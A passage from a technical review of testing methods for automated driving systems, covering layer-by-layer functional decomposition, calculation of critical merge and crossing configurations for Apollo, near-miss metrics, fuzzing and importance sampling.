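Other papers have tried to learn the whole range of failures at once. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) uses Bayesian inference to estimate which disturbances probably occurred, given that the run ended in failure. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of sensor errors that end in a collision.

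These methods are now better than the 2020 one at finding failures, but they have not been shown to make splitting unnecessary for crowded scenes. Delecki and colleagues' crosswalk scene has one car and one pedestrian, and the diffusion model's test intersection has the ego vehicle and one other car.

### Six layers of driving

Splitting by function brings back perception, which tests with ready-made vistas leave out. Christian Amersbach and Hermann Winner, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, developed the approach for a system that drives by itself on motorways while a human stays available to take over. They adapted a scheme that researchers had used to sort out which human errors lead to accidents, and arrived at six layers. For a van that has broken down in the ego vehicle's lane, the layers raise these questions:

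- *Access to information (layer 0).* Is the van within range of the sensors, with nothing in between?
- *Reception (layer 1).* Do the sensors detect it?
- *Processing (layer 2).* Does the software recognise it as a van?
- *Understanding (layer 3).* Does the software predict that the van will stay where it is?
- *Decision (layer 4).* Does the system plan to brake or change lanes in time?
- *Action (layer 5).* Do the brakes and steering carry out the plan?

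If the ego vehicle hits the van although it could have stopped, at least one layer must have failed. The tester can therefore turn the requirement "no avoidable collision" into a separate requirement for each layer, such as a minimum distance for detecting the van. Amersbach's doctoral thesis, *Functional Decomposition Approach* (2020), describes the steps as defining the layers and their interfaces, setting a pass criterion for each layer, identifying the parameters that affect it, and generating its tests.

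### Counting the tests

Amersbach and Winner estimated how many tests this would save in nine motorway scenarios, including a cut-in, the end of a traffic jam and a reconstruction of a 2016 Tesla crash in Switzerland. Testing every combination of parameter values would have taken about 10³¹ tests, so they settled for fewer combinations.

Their measure was *t-wise coverage*, which requires that for any t parameters, every combination of their values occurs in at least one test. Such tests can catch any fault that depends on t conditions or fewer. Each test covers many combinations at once, so the number of tests can be as low as the product of the t largest numbers of values. For ten parameters with ten values each, three-wise coverage takes at least 10³ = 1,000 tests, compared with ten billion to test every combination of all ten.

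Nobody knew how many conditions a fault in an automated vehicle depends on. In other kinds of software, researchers had found no fault that needed more than six conditions. Amersbach and Winner assumed three in the best case and ten in the worst.

| Coverage | Tests of the whole system | Tests of the separate layers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-wise | 6.8 million | 50,000 | About 130-fold |
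| Ten-wise | 670 trillion | 31 trillion | About 20-fold |

At ten seconds per test, one computer would finish the 50,000 tests in six days, while a million computers would need ten years to finish the 31 trillion. The method's value therefore depends heavily on a number that Amersbach and Winner had to guess.

The reduction has three causes. One is that many parameters matter only to some layers. The sun's position, for example, affects whether a camera is dazzled but doesn't affect the brakes. This roughly halves the number of tests at high coverage but increases it at low coverage, because the tester needs several sets of tests instead of one.

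A layer is also simpler than the whole system, so its faults should depend on fewer conditions. For instance, if each layer needs only nine-wise coverage instead of ten-wise, the number of tests falls about tenfold.

Finally, similar scenarios can share their perception tests, because a camera has to recognise a car against a low sun whether the car is changing lanes or standing in a traffic jam. At low coverage, sharing cuts the total number of tests by more than half. From nine-wise coverage upwards, it increases the total, because the combined perception scenario has more parameters with many possible values than any of the scenarios it replaces.

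Most of the reduction in tests comes from assuming that each layer needs less coverage than the whole system. In the example with ten values per parameter, the whole system needs 1,000 tests for three-wise coverage. If each of the six layers also needs three-wise coverage, the total can reach 6,000, which is more than without splitting. If two-wise coverage is enough for each layer, the total is 600. In the ten-wise estimate for the motorway system, the 20-fold reduction is about the product of a tenfold reduction from lower coverage and a twofold reduction from leaving out irrelevant parameters. The assumption is plausible, but Amersbach and Winner had no failure data from automated vehicles to support it.

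Amersbach's thesis gives the saving as up to two orders of magnitude. It leaves open how much coverage is enough and how finely to divide parameters such as speed. He and Winner also acknowledged the need to prove that separate tests of the layers could replace tests of the whole system.

### Errors that pass between layers

Such a proof is hard to give because the effect of an error in one layer depends on the others. Zhang and colleagues describe a camera that loses sight of the car ahead for a single frame because of glare. The tracking software will very likely keep track of the car through that frame, so a strict perception test would report a failure that makes no difference to the driving. But Tang, Bruto da Costa and colleagues write in *Augmenting Scenario Description Languages for Intelligence Testing of Automated Driving Systems* that a perception error in one frame may cause a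 collision half a minute later.

Two layers can also pass their own tests but fail together. Suppose the ego vehicle needs 5 seconds to cross a road on which cars drive at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), so the planning software is right to go if the nearest car is at least 70 metres away. The perception software passes its test if the distances it reports are within 10% of the true distances. If a car is 64 metres away and the perception software reports 70, the ego vehicle goes, and the car arrives after 4.6 seconds, while the ego vehicle is still in its path.

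Engineers can prevent this with a *contract* between the layers. The perception layer guarantees an error of at most 10%, and the planning layer must be safe for any error up to that size. The planner would then wait unless the reported distance was at least 77 metres, since the true distance could then be as low as 70. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) discusses such contracts as a way to reuse perception tests with different planners. The drawback is that the ego vehicle rejects some safe gaps.

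Contracts are harder to write for errors that have no simple size, such as mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian. *Between environmental perception and decision-making*, a thesis from the Technical University of Dortmund, argues that whether a perception error is dangerous depends on the rest of the system and the traffic situation. Its solution is to run a given decision module through simulated scenarios, find which errors the module can tolerate, and derive the perception requirements from the results. These requirements are valid for that module, so a new version of it may need new ones.

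Splitting also affects what a tester can conclude about failure rates. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), most of them at the same Darmstadt institute as Amersbach and Winner, examine this for needless braking by emergency braking systems. Such a system brakes needlessly when it wrongly predicts a collision and its decision logic then acts on the prediction. The rate of needless braking is therefore the rate of false predictions times the probability that a false prediction triggers the brakes.

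Suppose the limit is one needless braking per million kilometres. By the rule of three, it takes 3 million kilometres without one to show that the system meets the limit. If false predictions occur once every 1,000 kilometres, a tester can measure their rate in a fairly short drive. The tester must then show that fewer than one in a thousand triggers the brakes, which takes 3,000 false predictions without braking. Collecting those on the road means driving 3 million kilometres again, so splitting alone does not reduce the driving needed. It helps only if the false predictions can come from elsewhere, for example from recordings made with an earlier vehicle. The tester then has to show that the old recordings lead to the same kinds of false prediction as new ones would, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to do that. The uncertainties also add up, so two results at 95%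 confidence support a combined claim at only 90%.

Backup systems raise a similar problem. If a camera and a radar each miss one object in a thousand and their errors are independent, both miss the same object one time in a million. But if one in a hundred of the camera's misses happens in heavy spray that also blinds the radar, those cases alone make both miss the same object one time in 100,000, ten times as often. Betschinske and colleagues consider neglected dependencies a threat to every split of this kind. They reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving and found that none could fully replace it.

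An alternative is to test the whole system but judge its functions separately. Tang and colleagues attach time limits to each function in a scenario. For example, the system must detect a car within 0.2 seconds of the start and recognise it as a vehicle within another 0.1 seconds. If the run ends in a crash, the log shows which deadline the system missed first. This method still tests how the layers interact, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests.

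*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) presents a program that uses a language model to trace a failed run to the faulty module and then to the faulty code. In the paper's test cases, the failure became visible at most five seconds after the fault, so they do not include the half-minute delays that Tang and colleagues describe.

### When one neural network does everything

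An *end-to-end* system turns sensor data directly into steering, speed or a planned path. It may have no separate module for detection or prediction, in which case the tester cannot test it layer by layer. Most of the reduction in the number of tests is also lost, because it depends on knowing that some parameters do not affect some layers, and in a single network the position of the sun, for example, could affect the steering directly.

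Tang and colleagues point out that the functions remain, since any vehicle has to notice a red light and stop for it, whatever its design. A tester can still list the functions a scenario requires, but often has to infer from the vehicle's behaviour whether it performs them. For example, the tester can run the same approach to a junction with a red light and with a green one and compare the braking. If the vehicle brakes equally in both runs, it was not responding to the light. If it fails to stop at a red light, the tester cannot tell from this test whether it overlooked the light, misread the colour or decided badly.

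According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, some recent end-to-end systems produce intermediate results that people can interpret, in response to the complaint that such systems are black boxes. The survey also reports that researchers have begun to study cause and effect inside the networks by intervening in them. If a network also outputs the objects it has detected, a tester can check them as in a modular system. A correct list of objects is weaker evidence than it would be in a modular system, though, because the part of the network that steers may not rely on it.

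In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of practitioners, 65% of those who test end-to-end systems said they treat the systems as black boxes. Half said they use some internal information, which may mean checking signals between the network's layers. The survey describes such checks as still limited compared with what engineers can do in ordinary software.

Tests that don't need access to a system's internals carry over more easily to end-to-end autopilots. *FaultGene* (2026) uses a language model to write driving tests with built-in faults. Its tests ran successfully 93% of the time on a modular system and 90% on PilotNet, a network that steers directly from camera images. PilotNet only keeps a car in its lane, so this is an easy case. But splitting by road situation or by pairs of vehicles doesn't need internal access either, so these are the practical choices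 for a fully end-to-end autopilot.

### The three ways compared

Suppose an ego vehicle turns out of a side street at dusk and hits a car coming from the left. If it misjudged a gap that was plainly too short, a test of that road situation should reveal the fault. If the other car was signalling a turn and then drove straight on, pairwise tests are more likely to find the problem. If the camera detected the car too late because of the low sun, a test of the perception layer would show the fault most directly. If the camera was slightly inaccurate and the planner left no margin for error, all the separate tests might pass.

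| Way of splitting | What it finds | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By road situation | Wrong decisions about gaps and priority at merges and crossings | Responses to drivers who break the rules; trouble where two conflicts lie close together; perception faults | Roads with clear rules, and a reason to think that safe pieces make a safe route |
| By pairs of vehicles | Likely mistakes by one other driver that the autopilot can't handle | Many crashes that need a third vehicle; perception faults, unless sensor errors are among the disturbances | Realistic probabilities for drivers' mistakes, and many simulated runs |
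| By driving function | The function at fault, including perception | Errors that are harmless in each function but dangerous together | Access to the inside of the system, and a pass criterion for each function |

The evidence for the three approaches varies in strength. Li and colleagues used road situations to find faults in autopilots that others built. Corso and colleagues tested their own simple set of driving rules, with invented probabilities. Amersbach and Winner estimated how many tests would be needed but did not run them on a vehicle.

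A tester can combine these methods. They can use road situations to choose the junction and the few vehicles that matter there, then use probabilities for drivers' mistakes to extend the tests beyond nominal conditions. They can also test perception separately to find how large an error the decision software has to tolerate. Splitting by road situation also makes the runs easier to set up, because with only a few vehicles that all obey the rules, the tester can often calculate the hardest case from speeds and braking distances instead of searching for it.

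## Calculating the hardest test a vehicle can still pass

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a main road at a yield sign while another car comes along that road. If the other car is close, the ego vehicle has to wait. If it is far away, the ego vehicle should go. Somewhere in between is a distance at which going is only just safe. A *critical configuration* is a set of positions and speeds at this limit, and Li and colleagues showed in 2024 how to calculate it:

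1. Choose a type of vista and fix its details, such as the speed limit on the main road.
2. Find out how the vehicle brakes and accelerates.
3. Choose a speed for the ego vehicle, and place it just far enough from the merge or crossing to be able to stop.
4. Calculate how far away the arriving vehicle and the front vehicle must be for the ego vehicle to go ahead safely.
5. Run tests at these distances and around them.

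Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, presented 17 pieces of research, including this method, to 21 practitioners at a car company. The practitioners considered the method "highly valuable" because differences in performance show most clearly near the safety limit, but they were judging a summary at a workshop and had not tried it.

### Three functions that describe the vehicle

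A full physical model of a car would include its mass, tyres and engine. Li and colleagues use three functions instead:

- B(v) is the *braking distance*, the distance the vehicle needs to stop from speed v.
- AT(v, x) is the *acceleration time*, the time it needs to cover a distance x if it accelerates from speed v.
- AV(v, x) is the *acceleration speed*, the speed it has reached at the end of that distance.

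A tester can derive the functions from the autopilot's code if the code states how hard the vehicle may brake and accelerate. Apollo brakes at up to 6 m/s², but it doesn't brake that hard at once. Its deceleration builds up by 4 m/s² per second and eases off by 2 m/s² per second. A stop from 15 m/s (54 km/h) therefore has three parts:

| Part of the stop | Duration | Speed at the end | Distance |
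|---|---|---|---|
| Braking builds up to 6 m/s² | 1.5 s | 10.5 m/s | 20.3 m |
| Braking stays at 6 m/s² | 0.25 s | 9 m/s | 2.4 m |
| Braking eases off to zero | 3 s | 0 | 9.0 m |

The total is B(15) = 31.7 m. The same calculation gives 6.1 m from 5 m/s, 17.3 m from 10 m/s and 59.5 m from 80 km/h (22.2 m/s).

These stopping distances reflect Apollo's normal braking, whereas *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) defined the braking function as the shortest distance in which a vehicle can stop in an emergency. A car that braked at 8 m/s² from the first instant would stop from 15 m/s in 14 metres, less than half of Apollo's distance. The "hardest test" is therefore the hardest one a vehicle can pass with Apollo's normal braking, and the same car could pass harder ones if it braked harder.

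Some autopilots have no such settings to read. An end-to-end system may leave braking to a neural network, so the tester has to measure how the vehicle brakes. To find B(v), the tester starts the vehicle at speed v towards an obstacle and repeats the run, moving the obstacle a little farther away each time, until the vehicle stops without hitting it. To find AT and AV, the tester lets the vehicle accelerate on a clear road and records the time taken and the speed reached after x metres.

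Measured stopping distances can be imprecise. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), Li and colleagues report that MILE, a neural network that directly controls steering and braking, needed 2.4 metres to stop from both 4 m/s and 5 m/s. The network may brake harder at higher speeds, but the equal distances also suggest a measurement error. If a tester underestimates B, the ego vehicle starts too close to stop in time, which makes the test unfair.

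### Merging at a yield sign

Let the ego vehicle be x_e metres before the merging point, travelling at speed v_e. The arriving vehicle is x_a metres before the same point on the main road, and the front vehicle is x_f metres beyond it. The speed limit on the main road is v_lim.

During caution, the ego vehicle must be able to stop before the merging point:

B(v_e) ≤ x_e.

Li and colleagues start their merging tests with x_e equal to B(v_e), the last moment at which the ego vehicle can still choose to stop in time.

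To go ahead safely, it must meet two conditions. One concerns the arriving vehicle:

B(v_lim) + v_lim · AT(v_e, x_e) ≤ x_a.

The ego vehicle takes time AT(v_e, x_e) to reach the merging point. In that time, the arriving vehicle covers a distance of v_lim · AT(v_e, x_e) if it drives at the speed limit. The remaining distance, x_a − v_lim · AT(v_e, x_e), must be at least B(v_lim) so that the arriving vehicle can still stop before the merging point. Bozga and Sifakis use the same requirement in their theorem.

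The other condition concerns the front vehicle:

B(AV(v_e, x_e)) ≤ x_f.

The ego vehicle reaches the merging point at speed AV(v_e, x_e) and must then be able to stop behind the front vehicle, even if that vehicle is standing still.

Now take Apollo at 15 m/s, with a limit of 80 km/h on the main road. The ego vehicle starts 31.7 metres from the merging point. Accelerating, it gets there in 1.97 seconds, in which time the arriving vehicle covers 22.2 × 1.97 = 43.8 metres. Adding the arriving vehicle's braking distance gives

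x_a ≥ 59.5 + 43.8 = 103.3 m.

The ego vehicle is then travelling at 17.4 m/s and needs 40.1 metres to stop, so x_f must be at least 40.1 metres. In the critical configuration for this speed, the arriving vehicle is at 103.3 metres and the front vehicle is at 40.1 metres.

More than half of the 103.3 metres is the arriving vehicle's braking distance. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues give a shorter condition for both merges and crossings that leaves out this distance and only requires the ego vehicle to reach the conflict point no later than the arriving vehicle. The limit for this merge would then be 43.8 metres, at which both vehicles reach the merging point at the same instant, so a tester should use the longer condition for merges.

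Even the longer condition is lenient, because it only rules out a collision. The ego vehicle can still pull out in front of a driver who has priority and make that driver brake. If the ego vehicle is waiting right at the merging point, it needs no time to get there, so the limit is just the arriving vehicle's braking distance, 59.5 metres. A car at 80 km/h covers that in 2.7 seconds.

### Changing lanes

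A lane change follows the same reasoning, except that Li and colleagues assume the ego vehicle keeps its speed constant. If it travels x_e metres before it reaches the other lane, it takes x_e / v_e seconds. The conditions for going ahead are

B(v_lim) + v_lim · x_e / v_e ≤ x_a and B(v_e) ≤ x_f.

Here x_a is how far the arriving vehicle is behind the point where the ego vehicle enters the new lane, and x_f is how far the front vehicle is ahead of that point. To be cautious, the ego vehicle must be able to stop behind the car ahead in its old lane. This requires B(v_e) ≤ x_f′, where x_f′ is the distance to that car.

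In the tests, the ego vehicle travels x_e = 13.5 metres during the lane change. At 15 m/s this takes 0.9 seconds, and the arriving vehicle must be at least 59.5 + 20 = 79.5 metres behind. If a stationary car was 31.7 metres ahead in the old lane, it is 18.2 metres ahead by the time the ego vehicle has moved over. The ego vehicle can no longer stop behind it, so a driver who starts this manoeuvre has to finish it.

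### Crossing at a yield sign

At a crossing, the two vehicles share only a stretch of road, the *critical zone*, and then go separate ways. Let c be the length of this zone along the ego vehicle's route. The ego vehicle has to cover x_e + c metres to get out of it, and must do so before the arriving vehicle comes in:

v_lim · AT(v_e, x_e + c) ≤ x_a.

There is no braking distance in this condition, because the ego vehicle has already left the zone when the arriving vehicle gets there. After the crossing, the ego vehicle must still be able to stop behind the front vehicle, whose distance x_f now counts from the far end of the zone:

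B(AV(v_e, x_e + c)) ≤ x_f.

The condition for caution is again B(v_e) ≤ x_e, with x_e measured to the near edge of the zone.

In the 2024 tests, the zone is 24 metres long and the speed limit on the other road is 80 km/h. At 10 m/s, Apollo starts 17.3 metres from the zone and must travel 41.3 metres to clear it. This takes about 3.3 seconds, during which the arriving vehicle travels 73.9 metres. Apollo leaves the zone at about 15.1 m/s and needs 32.2 metres to stop. In the critical configuration, the arriving vehicle is therefore 73.9 metres before the zone and the front vehicle is 32.2 metres beyond it.

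### Crossing at traffic lights

With traffic lights, the ego vehicle races the signal instead of another car. Let t_y be the duration of the yellow light and t_r the time during which all the lights at the junction are red, before the cross street gets its green. Li and colleagues take the worst moment, when the light turns yellow just after the ego vehicle has decided to go. It must enter the zone before its own light turns red, and leave before the cross street's light turns green:

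AT(v_e, x_e) ≤ t_y and AT(v_e, x_e + c) ≤ t_y + t_r.

The conditions for stopping at the light and for stopping behind the front vehicle are the same as at a yield sign.

In the tests, the yellow light lasts three seconds and the all-red phase lasts two. At 10 m/s, Apollo enters the 24-metre zone after about 1.6 seconds and leaves it after 3.3, so it can go if the front vehicle is at least 32.2 metres beyond the zone. From a standstill at the edge of the zone, it needs 5.4 seconds to cross, but the yellow and all-red phases together last only five. Crossing would be unsafe however far away the front vehicle is, so Apollo should stay stopped.

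### How the limit changes with speed

The table shows how far away the arriving vehicle must be at Apollo's limit, for different starting speeds of the ego vehicle.

| Speed of ego vehicle | Merge at yield sign | Lane change | Crossing at yield sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 59.5 m | Not tested | 120.0 m |
| 5 m/s | 84.1 m | 119.6 m | 84.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 95.1 m | 89.6 m | 73.9 m |
| 15 m/s | 103.3 m | 79.5 m | 71.5 m |
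| 20 m/s | Not tested | 74.5 m | Not tested |

For a merge, a faster ego vehicle needs a larger gap, because it starts farther from the merging point and takes longer to get there. For a crossing, it needs a smaller gap, because a vehicle that is already moving clears the 24 metres sooner than one that starts from rest. A faster ego vehicle also completes a lane change sooner. A tester therefore can't assume that the highest speed is the hardest case. Li and colleagues calculated a separate limit for each speed, in steps of 5 m/s.

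The limits also depend heavily on the autopilot. Autoware, another open-source system, accelerates at no more than 1 m/s², half of Apollo's maximum. It needs about 7.4 seconds to clear the 24-metre zone from a standstill, so the arriving vehicle would have to be about 165 metres away instead of 120. InterFuser, an end-to-end autopilot, never exceeded 5 m/s when Li and colleagues measured its top speed. InterFuser also drove the arriving vehicle in their tests, and the limit for a merge at 4 m/s was only 4.2 metres, about the length of a car.

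The method thus matches the difficulty of the tests to each autopilot's abilities. An autopilot that accelerates weakly gets easier tests, and it can pass all of them if its decisions account for its weak acceleration. The tests do not show whether that acceleration is good enough for real traffic.

### Why the limit is conservative

The calculation combines several worst cases:

- The ego vehicle approaches as fast as it can while still being able to stop.
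- It then accelerates as hard as it can until it is through.
- The arriving vehicle drives at the speed limit and doesn't slow down until the ego vehicle has reached the merge or crossing.
- The front vehicle is stationary.

If any of these is false, the ego vehicle may be able to proceed safely in a smaller gap. For example, the arriving driver may see the ego vehicle and slow down. This can happen in the simulation too, because the autopilot under test also drives the arriving vehicle.

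The ego vehicle can also merge with less distance to the front vehicle if the arriving vehicle is farther away. If it keeps its speed in the merge at 15 m/s instead of accelerating, it reaches the merging point in 2.11 seconds instead of 1.97, so the arriving vehicle must be at least 106.5 metres away, 3.2 metres more than before. But it needs only 31.7 metres to stop behind the front vehicle, 8.4 metres less. The point (103.3, 40.1) is therefore the limit for a vehicle that accelerates fully, and the ego vehicle can sometimes merge safely with a front vehicle closer than 40.1 metres. Li and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024, although they treated both distances as strict minimums in their 2025 paper.

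An autopilot that goes ahead below the calculated limit has therefore not necessarily made a mistake, so the tester has to look at what happened in the run. But a crash counts against the autopilot on either side of the limit, because the ego vehicle starts where it can still stop. Waiting is always a safe response, and a test case needs only one safe response to be realistic.

The other vehicles must also be able to respond safely. If the ego vehicle waits at a merge, the arriving vehicle drives past and has to stop behind the stationary front vehicle. Li and colleagues therefore leave out merges and lane changes in which x_a + x_f is less than B(v_lim), which is 59.5 metres for Apollo. In *CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), the paper on their test program, they argue that with these precautions any safety violation in a run indicates a defect in the autopilot.

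That argument is only as reliable as the three functions. The formulas also treat vehicles as points, so a tester has to allow for their length, which matters far more at 4.2 metres than at 103.

### From one limit to a set of tests

The critical configuration is useful because it can stand for many other cases. With the ego vehicle's position and speed fixed, a case becomes easier if the arriving vehicle or the front vehicle is farther away and neither is closer. For the merge at 15 m/s, (120, 60) is easier than (103.3, 40.1). The order is only partial, because some cases can't be ranked against each other. For example, (150, 30) is neither harder nor easier than (103.3, 40.1), since it leaves more room behind but less ahead.

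In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues define one case as harder than another if every response that is safe in the harder case is also safe in the easier one. For example, a vehicle that can merge safely with 103.3 metres behind it and 40.1 metres ahead could safely make the same merge with 120 metres behind and 60 ahead.

An autopilot that passes at the critical configuration is physically able to pass at larger distances too. Li and colleagues assume that it will, and call this assumption *rationality*, meaning that an autopilot that handles a hard case also handles every easier one of the same kind. They adapt the idea from a principle in AI research that a system with a goal, and the knowledge that an action leads to it, will take that action. If an autopilot is rational, one pass at the critical configuration covers all the cases with larger distances, but five of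 the eight autopilots they tested were not rational.

For each starting speed, Li and colleagues vary x_a and x_f from 0 to 320 metres in steps of 40, which gives nine values for each distance and 81 combinations. They expect no difficulty beyond 320 metres. They also test the critical values, and wherever the ego vehicle waits at one grid point and goes at the next, they test distances in between.

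For the merge at 10 m/s, the refined grid has 13 values for each distance, with steps as small as five metres near where the vehicle switches from waiting to going. This makes 169 combinations, minus the unrealistic ones. A grid with five-metre steps everywhere would have 65 × 65 = 4,225 combinations.

The saving also depends on the autopilot being rational. If an autopilot goes safely with the arriving vehicle at 200 metres and again at 240, the program doesn't check for faults in between, because both results are the same. A rational autopilot has no faults there, but the tester can't know in advance that the autopilot is rational.

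### Tests that are impossible or too easy

The calculation helps a tester avoid both *false rejections*, in which a vehicle fails a test it had no chance of passing, and *false acceptances*, in which it passes a test that was too easy to be informative.

False rejections are common when a program places vehicles without checking what they can do. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of one method that started scripted cars in random positions and moved them at constant speed. The scripted cars were at fault in all 1,109 accidents it produced. Li and colleagues also examined 104 accidents from the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark for autopilots, and found that 25 were not the ego vehicle's fault.

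False acceptances are harder to notice, because nobody investigates a pass. Li and colleagues illustrate them with a merge in which the ego vehicle ignores the other car completely. Both vehicles keep their speeds, and a collision is possible only if both are within d metres of the merging point at the same time. That requires

|x_e / v_e − x_a / v_a| ≤ d / v_e + d / v_a,

where v_a is the arriving vehicle's speed. The left side is the difference between their arrival times, and the right side is how close together those times have to be for the vehicles to meet. If both drive at the same speed and d is 5 metres, they can collide only if their starting distances differ by 10 metres or less. Suppose a tester draws each distance at random between 0 and 100 metres. The chance that they differ by more than 10 metres is 0.9², or 81%. An autopilot that never looks at the main road would pass about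 four tests in five.

Li and colleagues therefore call a case *irrelevant* if the ego vehicle can pass it without changing its speed. At the yield-sign crossing, an ego vehicle that stays at 10 m/s takes 4.13 seconds to cover the 41.3 metres, and the arriving vehicle covers 91.8 metres in that time. If the arriving vehicle is farther away than that, the ego vehicle crosses first without reacting. If it is between 73.9 and 91.8 metres away, the ego vehicle has to accelerate to go first. For the merge at 15 m/s, this range is only 3.2 metres wide, from 103.3 to 106.5 metres. A grid with 40-metre steps would probably miss it, which is a good reason to calculate where it is.

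A case can also be too easy because the arriving vehicle is very close. At 22.2 m/s, a car ten metres from the merging point passes it in under half a second, so an ego vehicle two seconds away can ignore the car and still merge safely behind it. Among cases where the ego vehicle should wait, the informative ones are therefore those where failing to wait would put it in the other car's way.

The calculated limit also shows when an autopilot avoids collisions only by waiting needlessly. If the ego vehicle still waits when the arriving vehicle is 200 metres from the crossing and the front vehicle is 200 metres past it, the autopilot is rejecting a gap more than twice as long as the ego vehicle needs.

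## Searching for edge cases that cannot be calculated

Li and colleagues' formulas give the hardest passable test when two or three vehicles meet and the other drivers obey the rules. No such formula exists for a driver who overtakes and then brakes, or for a motorcycle on a wet road at night. To find these edge cases, testers have to run simulations and look for failures. They can use an optimisation program that searches for dangerous scenarios, make drivers' mistakes more frequent than in real traffic, work through combinations of conditions, or recreate crashes from accident records.

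### Measuring a near miss

Most simulated drives end safely, so a search program has to recognise which of two safe drives came closer to a crash. Researchers began to develop measures for this in the 1970s, to study human drivers. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, review a large number of them, including these two:

- *Time to collision* is how long it would take two vehicles to collide if they carried on as predicted, for instance at constant speed. It is infinite if they would miss each other.
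- *Post-encroachment time* is the time between one vehicle leaving a shared stretch of road and another entering it.

Suppose the ego vehicle is crossing a main road at 10 m/s. It will enter the critical zone after 15 metres and clear it after 24 metres. Another car, 30 metres from the zone, approaches at 15 m/s. If neither changes speed, the ego vehicle will be in the zone from 1.5 to 2.4 seconds from now, and the other car will enter it after 2 seconds. The time to collision is therefore 2 seconds. But the other driver brakes at 3 m/s² and reaches the zone after 2.76 seconds, so the post-encroachment time is 2.76 − 2.4 = 0.36 seconds.

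A low time to collision doesn't always mean danger. An ego vehicle that rolls towards the end of a queue at 1 m/s, with 1 metre to go, has a time to collision of 1 second. But it only has to brake at v² / (2d), or about 0.5 m/s², which passengers would hardly feel. At 20 m/s and 40 metres from the queue, the time to collision is 2 seconds, but the vehicle has to brake at about 5 m/s².

A low post-encroachment time may even be intentional. *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (2024) reports that one system for coordinating automated vehicles at an intersection produced more low values, while traffic flowed better. Coordinated vehicles can pass each other more closely than uncoordinated ones, although the researchers are considering larger distances to leave more time to react.

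The opposite error is worse for a search. If the other car in the near miss had been 37 metres away and nobody had braked, it would have entered the zone 0.07 seconds after the ego vehicle left. The time to collision would have been infinite throughout, the same value as on an empty road. A program that searched only for low times to collision would favour traffic queues and overlook this case. Westhofen and colleagues therefore advise using several measures together at urban intersections.

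### Optimisation and fuzzing

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program altered inputs until something breaks. In traffic simulations, the inputs can be the manoeuvres of the other vehicles. An early program of this kind, AV-Fuzzer, scores each drive by how much room the ego vehicle had to spare at the worst moment. Guanpeng Li, Yiran Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, define this room as

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

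where d_safe is how far the vehicle can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is how far it travels while braking as hard as is comfortable. With 40 metres of clear road and a stopping distance of 32 metres, δ is 8 metres. The search then works as follows:

1. Create a set of random scenarios, each with a list of manoeuvres for the other vehicles.
2. Run each scenario, measure δ four times a second and keep the lowest value.
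3. Select scenarios with low values, replace some of their manoeuvres or swap vehicles between them, and run the results.
4. When a scenario comes close to a crash, try small variations of it.
5. When the values stop improving, start again with scenarios unlike any tried before.

The second and third steps form a *genetic algorithm*, a method modelled on natural selection.

The researchers tested a 2019-era version of Apollo for ten hours on a simulated motorway and ten hours in a simulated town. Each run took 3.6 minutes, which allowed about 330 runs in total. AV-Fuzzer found 13 scenarios that ended in a crash. In the same time, a rival method called adaptive stress testing found five, and random manoeuvres produced one.

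The researchers then let AV-Fuzzer search for another 180 hours. It found 46 more crashes, bringing the total to 59, but all of them belonged to the five types that had appeared in the first 20 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that the search was saturated. But the search covered only two roads, and the other vehicles could only change speed, follow their lane or change lanes, so Apollo may have had other faults that this search could not reach.

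Optimisation typically repeats itself, since a program that rewards danger keeps returning to the same dangerous scenarios. It also isn't guaranteed to find the worst case. Li and colleagues point out that combining two dangerous scenarios need not produce a more dangerous one. A low δ doesn't show which vehicle is at fault, which helps explain why the scripted vehicles caused so many of AV-Fuzzer's crashes in the later analysis of 192 accidents.

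### Changing the odds

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step of the simulation, the program chooses a disturbance, such as another car braking. It gets a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for choosing unlikely disturbances, so it learns to look for the most likely crashes. Researchers used the method on aircraft collision-avoidance systems before applying it to cars.

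The reinforcement learning method found five crashes in Apollo, of only two types, even after 200 hours. Guanpeng Li and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning has to see similar situations many times, which rarely happens when vehicles can move in endlessly different ways. However, they had built a competing program, and they adapted the reinforcement learning method to their simulator themselves.

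*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) compared a genetic algorithm with reinforcement learning on a simple two-lane motorway, where the other car had only five possible actions. The genetic algorithm did better when the learner earned a reward for every crash, but reinforcement learning did better when the learner earned it only for crashes that the ego vehicle should have avoided. The ranking of search methods depends on the simulator and the reward, so AV-Fuzzer's 13 to 5 result doesn't show which is better in general.

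*Importance sampling* estimates how often an autopilot would crash in real traffic, which the other two methods do not. The tester makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and corrects for this when counting the crashes. If an event has probability p in real traffic and the tester draws it with probability q, each crash that follows from it counts as p/q crashes.

Suppose the autopilot crashes only when the car ahead brakes hard. Drivers do this in one encounter in 1,000, and the autopilot then crashes one time in ten, so the true rate is one crash in 10,000 encounters. A thousand ordinary runs will probably contain no crash. If the tester makes the car ahead brake hard in half the runs, about 50 of the thousand end in a crash. Each one counts 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 times, and the estimate is

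50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001,

which is the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 500,000 runs to collect 50 crashes. Delecki and colleagues' crosswalk test used importance sampling too.

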